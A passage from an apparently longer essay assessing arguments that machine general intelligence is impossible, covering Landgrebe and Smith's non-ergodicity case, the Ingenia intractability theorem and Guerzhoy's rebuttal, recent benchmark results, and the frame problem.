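- *Drivenness.* Energy keeps flowing in, so the system does not settle into equilibrium. Animals stay in this condition by eating.
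- *Context-dependence.* The surroundings affect what belongs to the system and which states it can be in.
- *Chaos.* Tiny differences at the start can grow into large differences later.

Living organisms have all seven properties, several of which are not very hard to model on their own. A refrigerator, for example, is driven, because it draws electricity to stay colder than the kitchen. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found chaos in three short equations that any laptop can solve numerically. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, therefore considers only systems that have all seven, which seems the fairest way to read the argument.

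The worst problem is probably that complex systems have no fixed set of possible states. Nobody can list everything that people might talk about next year, whereas the designer of a chess program can list every legal move in advance.

A system without an exact solution can still have a usable model. Nobody has a practical general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another, but as Simon points out, NASA steered a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres wide, 7 million miles from Earth, and changed the asteroid's course. Weather models are also useful, within limits. According to USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a report on a seminar with Landgrebe and Smith in Lugano, weather models give detailed forecasts for the next few days and only general ones after that.

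Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on what it is for. Landgrebe and Smith accept this. In their book, as quoted by Simon, they define a model as adequate if its errors don't stop it from meeting the requirements its builders have set. So they have to show that no model could meet the requirements for human-level intelligence, which is much harder than showing that no model will be exact.

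### Two kinds of average

*Why machines will still not rule the world* puts non-ergodicity at the formal core of the argument. If one person rolls a die ten thousand times, the average will be close to 3.5. If ten thousand people roll a die once each, the average will also be close to 3.5. A process is *ergodic* if these two averages agree in the long run, so that one long history is as informative as a survey of all possible histories. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means

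(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows,

where the left side is the average along a single history and E[X], the ensemble average, is the average over all of them.

Equivalently, a process is ergodic if it has no separate regions in which a history can get stuck. For example, suppose a bag holds two trick coins, one with heads on both sides and the other with tails on both, and someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. This process is non-ergodic because each history is all heads or all tails, even though half the tosses across all possible histories are heads.

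Landgrebe and Smith borrow a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. The ensemble average of the growth factor, taken across many players, is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins as often as she loses multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, an average loss of about 5 per cent a round. If players start with £100, their expected wealth soon far exceeds the wealth of a player who wins half her rounds.

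| Rounds played | Average over all players | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | about £13,150 | £0.52 |

A few very lucky players hold most of the money. After a hundred rounds, only about one player in seven has more than she started with.

The gamble is a good warning against trusting averages, but an odd example of something that mathematics cannot model. One sentence can describe it, a short program can simulate it, and the table gives its behaviour exactly. The non-ergodicity disappears if one looks at the logarithm of wealth, which rises by 0.405 or falls by 0.511 each round. In the long run, it falls by an average of about 0.053 a round for every player.

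Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and answer that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack the recurrent patterns that make the gamble predictable. That may be so, but then the missing patterns support their conclusion and the non-ergodicity adds little to it. Human behaviour also has many recurrent patterns. People follow grammar, keep appointments and repeat anecdotes, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models capture mostly correct syntax. To reach their conclusion, they must also claim that intelligence depends on the irregular parts of behaviour and that no machine could handle enough of them.

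### From averages to learning

Their next step concerns machine learning. Suppose a company trains a program to recognise spam, tests it on 10,000 emails not used in training, and finds that it gets 2 per cent wrong. That share is the program's *empirical risk*. Its *true risk* is the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution of emails, meaning all the emails that could arrive, each weighted by how likely it is. If the test emails were a random sample from that distribution, a standard theorem guarantees that the two figures are probably close. With 10,000 emails, the chance that they differ by more than two percentage points is less than one in a thousand.

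The guarantee holds only while the distribution stays the same. If spammers change their methods, causing a *distribution shift*, the old test no longer guarantees anything about the program's performance. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so training data can never be an adequate sample of what comes later. According to USI, Smith said at the Lugano seminar that a training set needs to vary about as much as the data the system will work on, and that nobody can create such a set for human language.

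However, non-ergodicity does not imply distribution shift, or the reverse. The trick coins are non-ergodic, but after one toss a learner can predict every future toss of that coin. A yearly cycle of temperatures that repeats exactly is ergodic, since everyone who records it for long enough gets the same average, but a program that has seen only January to June will do badly in July. A learner needs the future to resemble the data it has already had, whether or not the process is ergodic.

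The size of the shift matters too. If 95 per cent of next year's emails come from the old distribution and the program gets every one of the others wrong, its error rate will rise from 2 per cent to 0.95 × 2 + 5 = 6.9 per cent, but the program will still be useful. The argument that the machine will fail because the distribution will shift therefore requires the shift to be large in the respects that matter for the task.

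Landgrebe and Smith write the condition for a shift as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀, where D₀ is the training distribution and D₁ the one the system meets in use. Read literally, this condition treats the distributions as sets and holds whenever some cases met in use were missing from the training data. But those cases may still be of a familiar kind. A child who has learned to add can work out 4,817 + 2,956 without having seen that sum before, because she has learned a rule that covers it. A machine that has learned a suitable rule could do the same.

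Statistical learning theory gives engineers a reason to expect a machine to succeed under certain conditions. When those conditions do not hold, the theory no longer provides that reason, but the machine may still succeed, and engineers can test it to find out.

### Programs that exist but that nobody can find

Defenders of neural networks often appeal to the *universal approximation theorem*. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a network with a large enough single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what she does, it seems to follow that some network would produce it.

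Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but reply that it proves only that the network exists, and that training on finite data might never find it. They add that the theorem covers a fixed function on a fixed range of inputs, whereas the situations people face have no fixed range and the right response to a situation may change. Their first point is sound, and the theorem does not prove that training will work. The second is weaker, because the inputs can include the person's history and surroundings. The right answer to "How is your mother?" changes from year to year because the facts about her change, and a function that takes those facts as inputs can stay fixed.

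They give a similar answer to the argument that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions of a complex system, not that its dynamics would be uncomputable if they were known. For a brain, they estimate, one would have to specify the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as an environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Their argument needs the claim that the model cannot be obtained, but in the same paper they again confuse this with uncomputability when they write that processes people cannot model mathematically "are not computable".

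This claim succeeds as an answer to the argument from physics. But demanding the quantum state of every particle is reasonable only if a model needs that much detail, and the evidence from neuroscience suggests that much of it is unnecessary.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment. That seems to me beside the point, because a living brain is also one path of such a system and has no model that predicts its whole environment. If the simulation received real sights and sounds and responded as the brain would, it would deal with the environment as well as the brain does.

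### Whether engineers need such a model

The premise that only emulation will work has drawn the most criticism. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. The second claim may be true, but the first is false because rockets can reach the moon. He thinks that AI research aims to find out how much of cognition is computable, and that emulating the human brain is at most one way to do that.

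Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI makes this objection harder to answer. Under that definition, a machine counts as an AGI if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do, whether or not it works as they do. In their 2026 paper they argue that intelligent behaviour needs the entire human system, since drugs or brain disorders that disturb one part of it can do so much harm. This shows that the parts of a human brain depend on one another, but not that a different design would need the same parts. An electric car, for example, runs without the spark plugs that a petrol car needs.

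The premise that emulation needs a predictive model also has problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader who admired the book's research but was not convinced, points out that people build things they do not understand "all the time". The developers of language models, for example, had no theory beforehand of what the trained system would say. Landgrebe and Smith would call the trained network itself an implicit mathematical model, found by an optimisation algorithm, and deny that it is adequate. But then we can only learn how adequate such a model is, or could become, by seeing what it can do.

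Rapaport also objects that a model need not be perfect. Every model leaves things out, and so does every animal's picture of its surroundings. He quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that anyone who tried to take account of everything would be unable to act. On this view, working from a partial model is part of intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that perfection plays no role in their argument, and that people have no idea how to emulate intelligence "at any level of exactness". Their definition of "adequate" allows for harmless errors, which supports the first claim, but the second is hard to reconcile with their acceptance that partial models already exist.

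Rapaport's complaint that Landgrebe and Smith infer "nobody ever will" from "nobody now can" applies especially to their treatment of future mathematics. They write that the discoveries needed would be more far-reaching than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that such an advance will never come. Rapaport answers that people before Newton could not have imagined calculus either, and that the opinion of two great physicists is not a proof. He adds that Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, whose textbook on complex systems Landgrebe and Smith rely on, reject the idea that such systems are by nature incomprehensible and call them "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith have responded that the word refers to rules that nature follows, which people may be unable to work out.

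The book contains one attempt at a direct proof, which is that any program consists of basic computable steps and so can only model a logic system. Simon thinks this confuses the model with the thing it models. The computer that runs a weather model is a logic system, but the model is still about the weather. He mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Its patterns can become so intricate that the only way to find out what they will do is to run it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a program only mimics some of a complex system's output, but output is what matters to someone who wants a machine that behaves intelligently.

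Some philosophers side with Landgrebe and Smith. Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's Why Machines Will Never Rule* includes an essay in which Emanuele Martinelli gives his own argument that AI is impossible. Another contributor, Ragnar Fjelland, agrees that computers will not acquire general intelligence but thinks they may rule the world anyway.

### People also learn from a limited past

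If the world is too irregular for a machine to learn from past examples, it is puzzling how people manage, since they also have only a limited past to learn from and meet situations unlike any they have seen. I will call this the parity objection. Rapaport raises it about language. Landgrebe and Smith argue in the book that nobody could begin to collect the data a network would need to respond well in any conversation. But children learn to hold conversations after hearing only a small fraction of what people say, and Rapaport asks whether they have some "mysterious, vitalistic ability" that machines must lack.

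People could not cope with new situations unless past experience contained enough regularity to prepare them. If it does, a machine might exploit the same regularity.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But natural selection has prepared the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then learns while growing up. If the world changes enough, the past is as poor a guide for a brain as for a machine. For example, birds that evolved on islands without predators often had no defence when sailors brought rats and cats.

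Defenders of the claim could say instead that brains use their past in a way that nobody can model, and a materialist can consistently hold this. But it gives up the argument that machines cannot learn enough because their data are a bad sample. The case would again depend on the premise that a machine must work as a brain does. The parity objection also has a limit. It shows that finite experience can be enough for some learner, but leaves open whether engineers will find a learning method that uses it as well.

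Simon makes a related point about how well people cope with complex systems. Nobody deals with a hurricane or a stock market crash by intuition alone, and the best tools include computer models. People do not cope with a storm if coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of it, but if coping means doing what people actually do, imperfect models may be enough. Landgrebe and Smith reply that their book contains no argument like the one Simon attacks, though he traces it to an article they published in 2021. Even so, people's limited success with hurricanes and markets is a reason not to set the standard for machines too high.

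### Conversation and unfamiliar puzzles

Landgrebe and Smith make testable predictions. In 2019 they argued that the behaviour found in human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically and therefore cannot be programmed. Their book calls mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few months after the book. Rapaport, who denies that ChatGPT understands anything, wrote in 2023 that it arguably produces appropriate responses to any conversation taken as a whole. Astral Codex Ten was more cautious and thought that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress with meaning, but that their grasp of the practical side of conversation was still in doubt.

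Landgrebe and Smith regard language models as *narrow* AI, with a very wide repertoire that is still limited to their training data. In the 2026 paper they predict that machines will fail on tests with new material, because they cannot handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a word or piece of a word. Taken literally, the prediction was already false when they made it, since language models routinely answer users' paragraphs, almost all of which are sequences that appear in no training set. A more charitable version is that machines will fail when a problem requires a method unlike those in their training data.

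As evidence they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave language models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved the puzzle with a few discs and failed completely with more. But a tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023. The solution is also in many textbooks. The experiment therefore tested whether models could carry out a long procedure without a mistake. Their failure shows a real weakness, though one that has little to do with novelty.

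ARC-AGI is a better test. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the original version to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. Landgrebe and Smith quote Chollet in their book as a thinker close to their own views. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, when leading models scored only a few per cent. In February 2026 Google reported a score of 84.6 per cent for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model.

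ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games. Players get no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score at release was about 0.5 per cent, which looked like strong support for Landgrebe and Smith. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name reached 30.16 per cent four months later.

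*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the same model, each obtained with a different *harness*, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and manages the model's memory. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models, and 99.9 per cent on a harness with memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

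The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5. The higher score also counts against the claim that no machine can do something, because a machine includes all of its software. The gap between the two scores suggests that much of what the model lacked was a good way of keeping track of a long game. By either score, machines went from almost total failure to most of the available marks within six months, on games that their developers could not see in advance. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI.

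Landgrebe and Smith could reply that each game is a logic system with fixed rules and a limited set of states, so success in it is no evidence about open-ended life. They said much the same in their book about DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. This is a fair limit on what the scores can show, but it also narrows their prediction. Since a machine can evidently work out unfamiliar rules for itself, they would have to claim only that it cannot cope with environments whose rules keep changing, rather than with novelty in general.

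### Software engineering and research

Work on real software is closer to that kind of environment, though measuring it has proved difficult. SWE-bench gives an AI system problems that programmers reported in public software projects, and the system has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. By early 2026 the best systems scored about 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked.

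In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting this score. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, a sign that the benchmark had leaked into their training data.

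Leaked answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. Landgrebe and Smith rightly conclude that the score is poor evidence of ability, but the audit does not show that an accurate score would be lower.

Landgrebe and Smith point to a wider pattern of problems with how AI models are tested. A systematic review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect whether test questions have leaked into training data. When AI models grade other models' answers, they tend to favour longer ones, whatever their quality. On a popular leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They write that such audits weaken the case for general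 intelligence in machines but do not provide a case against it.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to be a better test, with longer tasks and precautions against leaks. Leading models solved roughly 23 per cent of its tasks at its release in 2025, when comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith find the contrast striking, though they concede that harder tasks explain some of it. They do not mention that the best reported Pro score has since risen to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI later found broken tasks in this benchmark too, and leaks become more likely as any benchmark ages, so the exact score is not very reliable. But a rise of this size would be hard to explain if the low score at release had reflected a permanent inability to handle unfamiliar code.

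Landgrebe and Smith also blame code from language models for high maintenance costs and for outages at Amazon in March 2026, arguing that the models do not take account of how a large system fits together. In a footnote, they add that such models are "very effective and efficient" for programmers who review the output carefully. That describes a capable but unreliable assistant, which is quite different from a system that fails whenever it meets something new.

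The best recent evidence on their side comes from research, where nobody can write the tests in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents wrote and ran the experiments themselves but fell short in interpreting the results, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both papers. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly. The study covered only two cases, and its judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Leading conferences also reject most of the papers that people submit.

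OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company made the measurements itself, and people still set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a Help Net Security report from the same month, adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Landgrebe and Smith would expect machines to need that help indefinitely, so a rise in the share of such tasks that agents finish alone would count against their prediction.

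## The claimed proof that human-like behaviour cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith claim, without proving it, that nobody could ever obtain a program that works as the mind does. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, claim to prove something similar in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that a program with human-like behaviour may exist and may even run quickly, but argue that finding it by learning from examples would take an astronomical amount of time or data. They call this result the Ingenia theorem, after a fictional engineer.

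### Hard problems and reductions

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. For many problems nobody knows such a method, although anyone can check a proposed answer quickly. Suppose a host wants to invite 25 of her 50 acquaintances without including any two who have quarrelled. Checking one guest list requires looking at 300 pairs, but there are more than 100 trillion possible lists.

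The class NP consists of problems whose proposed answers are quick to check in this way. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The host's problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it.

Researchers usually show that a problem is NP-hard by a *reduction*, a proof that a fast method for the problem would also solve one already known to be hard. For example, finding a large group of people who have all met one another is known to be hard. Someone with a record of who has met whom could list all the pairs who have not met and give this to the host as her list of quarrels. Any group she found without a "quarrel" would be a group in which everyone has met. A fast method for her problem would also solve the other one, so her problem is at least as hard.

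This works only if the host's method can handle any list of quarrels. Suppose each of her acquaintances has quarrelled with everyone else in their own family and with nobody outside it. She can then invite one person from each family. That method is fast, but it would not help with the other problem, because lists of people who have not met rarely follow this pattern.

### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, trying to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. Ingenia can freely use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data contain no errors or bias. Each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and Ingenia can keep drawing items at random from the distribution D of all such pairs. The finished program then faces situations from the same distribution, so the argument, unlike Landgrebe and Smith's,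 does not depend on distribution shift.

Situations are strings of n binary digits, so n measures how complicated a situation can be. For each situation s, some set B_s of behaviours is human-like, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours. The problem that the paper calls *AI-by-Learning* is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the probability of doing so by guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed inverse power of n, such as 1/n². If a quarter of all possible behaviours would pass as human, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², a program that succeeds 25.01 per cent of the time is good enough. Ingenia's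 probability of finding such a program on any given attempt can also be as small as the margin.

The paper assumes that human behaviour comes from a computation, which implies that a suitable program exists, but Ingenia still has to find it. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible programs even at a length of only 1,000 binary digits, so Ingenia cannot try them all.

### The reduction

The proof starts from a hard problem about binary strings, called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. A solver can draw random strings of n binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver is told that either some fast program of at most k digits gets every label right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and has to work out which is true. "Noticeably better" means being right with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is ½ and n is 400, the last term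 is about one in a million.

A solver who finds no pattern in the labels cannot easily tell whether there is none or whether it is well hidden. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is intractable, assuming that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows.

1. Suppose that some fast method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
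2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat each string as a "situation" and its label as the "human-like behaviour" in that situation, and set the length limit K equal to k.
3. Run M on these data to get a program.
4. Draw fresh strings and count how many of their labels the program gets right.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best program.
6. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

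If a perfect program exists, M will sometimes find a program that beats chance, and running M many times makes it very likely to find one. For instance, if M succeeds in one run out of a hundred, the probability that it fails a thousand times in a row is less than one in 20,000. If no program beats chance, M cannot produce one that does. So M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. The paper concludes that M cannot exist.

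### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but not in rigorous ones. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because these are also open-ended. They add that building a mind in pieces would not avoid the problem, since a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

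The claimed proof treats cognition as a form of computation and holds even if everything the brain computes is tractable. It therefore differs from Penrose's argument that the mind does something uncomputable. According to the proof, a human-like program would be unobtainable because the search for it is intractable.

Even if the proof is correct, NP-hardness concerns how difficulty grows with n and doesn't establish how hard a situation of any particular size is. Many intractable problems do become unmanageable at modest sizes, so *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes too far when it concludes from this that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on what AI or people can do. But the theorem alone doesn't show that everyday human situations are already complicated enough to be out of reach.

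### Two meanings of D

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, raises a more basic objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Guerzhoy argues that the original paper uses D for two different things. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples efficiently. The original paper's appendix also requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution".

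This undermines step 2, which gives M the strings and labels of an arbitrary puzzle as if they were human behaviour. M might learn well from human data and still fail completely on the puzzle, just as the host's rule about families fails for lists of people who have not met. There would then be no contradiction, and M could exist.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Guerzhoy points out that chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and that the scenes people look at have structure too. He thinks the proof shows only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists had known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a message into a short code that looks random, is probably one of them.

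To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted by subject. The proof uses no facts about people, so it applies equally to the photographs and implies that learning to label them is intractable. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it. The network chose from 1,000 labels, and its five best guesses included the correct one for about 85 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing.

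Classifying images could conceivably be intractable despite the success on ImageNet, since ImageNet pictures have a limited size. Guerzhoy therefore gives an even simpler example, learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A learner only has to find the right cut-off, however large the pictures are, but the proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

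Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Ingenia has perfect data and a very low pass mark. But Ingenia must find one method that works for every distribution, which is harder than a real engineer's task of finding a method that works for human behaviour. The result is therefore not a lower bound, as Guerzhoy notes.

### Easy cases of hard problems

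NP-hardness is about the worst case. On the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but some kinds of instance may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, in which the solver must make each letter in a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" true or false so that every condition holds. SAT is NP-hard even if no condition has more than three parts, but a computer can solve it quickly if no condition has more than two, a version called 2-SAT.

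With the conditions "a or b", "not b or c" and "not a or not c", if a is false, b must be true to satisfy the first, and c must then be true to satisfy the second. The third already holds because a is false. In 2-SAT, where each condition has two parts, a computer can follow such chains until no more choices are forced or it reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction it tries the opposite starting value, and if that fails too, there is no solution. With three parts to a condition, making one part false can leave a choice between the other two, and the number of combinations to explore may keep doubling.

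SAT is NP-hard, but its special case 2-SAT is tractable. Guerzhoy thinks the Ingenia argument is mistaken because it does not rule out the same possibility for human behaviour, which could be one of the easy cases or one of the hard ones.

### Inductive bias

A learner's success also depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit its data over others. Suppose each of the eight strings of three binary digits has a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen seven of the labels. Two rules still fit, one giving the last string a 0 and the other a 1. If every rule is equally likely, the learner can only guess. The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning generalise this point. They show that no method does better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems, so a method can do well only on problems that suit its bias.

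The network that learned ImageNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, so it favours rules that still identify a cat when it appears further to the left. This bias helps with photographs but not with randomly scrambled labels. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about human-like AI has to allow for such biases, because a method with a suitable bias might succeed where a search without one would fail. Children learn from limited experience, as the parity objection emphasises, so they evidently have a suitable bias for learning human behaviour, but it is unclear whether engineers can find one.

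The theorem cannot be about human behaviour alone. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program produces that behaviour, and they let Ingenia use any method. One possible method ignores the data and always prints that program. A real engineer couldn't use it, since nobody knows what the program is, but it would be fast and would solve the problem. The proof can exclude this method only if there are many possible targets, so that no single answer fits them all.

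Van Rooij presented a more careful version of the theorem in a talk reported by the Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek (2024). In that version, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every practical learning method makes assumptions, and the question is whether any of those assumptions suit human behaviour.

### The authors' later article

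Guerzhoy's rebuttal has since appeared in Computational Brain & Behavior, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and her co-authors do not seem to have published a direct answer. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. He replies that this condition excludes too little, because it still allows distributions full of ungrammatical sentences that people would rarely produce.

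In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in Current Directions in Psychological Science, van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as established. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, and they do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. In a draft, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way, but in the published article they changed this to "cannot realistically" and limited the claim to behaviour across all domains. They also acknowledged in a footnote to the draft that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks".

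At least one system has already learned some human-like behaviour from data. Researchers trained Centaur, a modified language model, on more than ten million decisions from psychology experiments, and it can predict the choices of participants whose data were not used to train it. Experiments cover only a small part of what people do, so Centaur does not refute the broader claim, but it suggests that human behaviour is much easier to learn than an arbitrary puzzle.

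Van Rooij and Guest also warn against treating prediction as explanation. People used tables to predict the tides long before they knew what causes tides, so psychologists have good reason not to mistake a successful AI model for a theory of the mind. But sailors could use the tables without that knowledge, and a machine could likewise functionally match a person without explaining anything about how people think.

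### The argument from evolution

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) also questions the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast method. Guerzhoy argues that if this assumption is true, and producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then human evolution was exponentially unlikely. He accepts that someone could believe this without contradiction, but he would rather doubt the assumption.

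This argument is weaker than his objection to the proof. Evolution only had to produce some creature capable of language, and many very different creatures might have qualified, whereas Ingenia has to match a particular set of behaviours given in advance. Someone could therefore think that copying human behaviour from data is intractable without thinking that human evolution was a near-miracle.

### What a repaired proof would need

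To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that a method for learning that particular behaviour would also solve a problem known to be hard. Guerzhoy thinks such a reduction is conceivable, but nobody has produced one.

One possible approach is to argue that people can follow some algorithms whose results are very hard to learn from examples. For instance, a person with pencil and paper can encrypt a message, and the result may look random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people can do little of this in their heads. If the data include their written working, the learner's task may become much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, prediction may be impossible, but this would show nothing interesting about human intelligence. Code may also already exist for most of the complicated algorithms that people carry out,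 and a learner could find it in its training data. A proof along these lines would have to identify human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important in its own right.

The proof would also have to cover methods whose inductive biases suit human behaviour, not just blind search. Guerzhoy still agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, and he accepts that people may never discover the biases needed to train it.

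## Common sense, bodies and living organisation

A learner with limited experience needs some sense of what to ignore. Someone who fetches a parcel from the next room does not wonder whether the trip will change the colour of the walls, though nobody taught them to ignore that possibility. Some critics of AI argue that this sense of what matters rests on practical know-how that nobody can write down. Others trace it to having a body, or to being a living thing that must keep itself alive. If these critics are right, a computer will always depend on people to tell it which facts are relevant to a problem.

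### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into what they called the *frame problem* when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. Suppose a robot knows that a red block is on a table, and that painting a block blue makes it blue. After painting the block, the robot cannot deduce from these facts that the block is still on the table. Someone has to add that painting leaves an object's position unchanged, that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, and so on. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 properties, that could require nearly 100,000 extra statements.

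Logicians have largely solved this version of it. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that, at least in simple cases, one rule for each property P is enough:

P holds after an action ⇔ the action makes P true, or P held before and the action does not make P false.

Philosophers borrowed the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how anyone works out which facts are relevant. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, illustrated it in 1984 with a story about robots. One of them learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The robot knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but had not worked out that the bomb would come along. Its designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off when this robot has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They teach their last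 robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences and ignoring them, when the bomb explodes.

Jerry Fodor, who had argued that the brain thinks by manipulating symbols, came to believe that the frame problem marks a limit of that theory. The rules in his account depend only on a symbol's form, but whether a belief is relevant depends on everything else one believes. A robot cannot avoid the problem by assuming that most things stay the same, because that assumption helps only if it already knows which properties are worth tracking. As an example, Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is running, so switching the refrigerator on changes a property of every particle in the universe.

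This is an argument from intractability, since a robot with unlimited time could check all its beliefs. But people don't have unlimited time either, and their neurons are far slower than a computer's circuits, so some fast way of judging relevance must exist, even if it sometimes goes wrong.

### Dreyfus and the unwritten background

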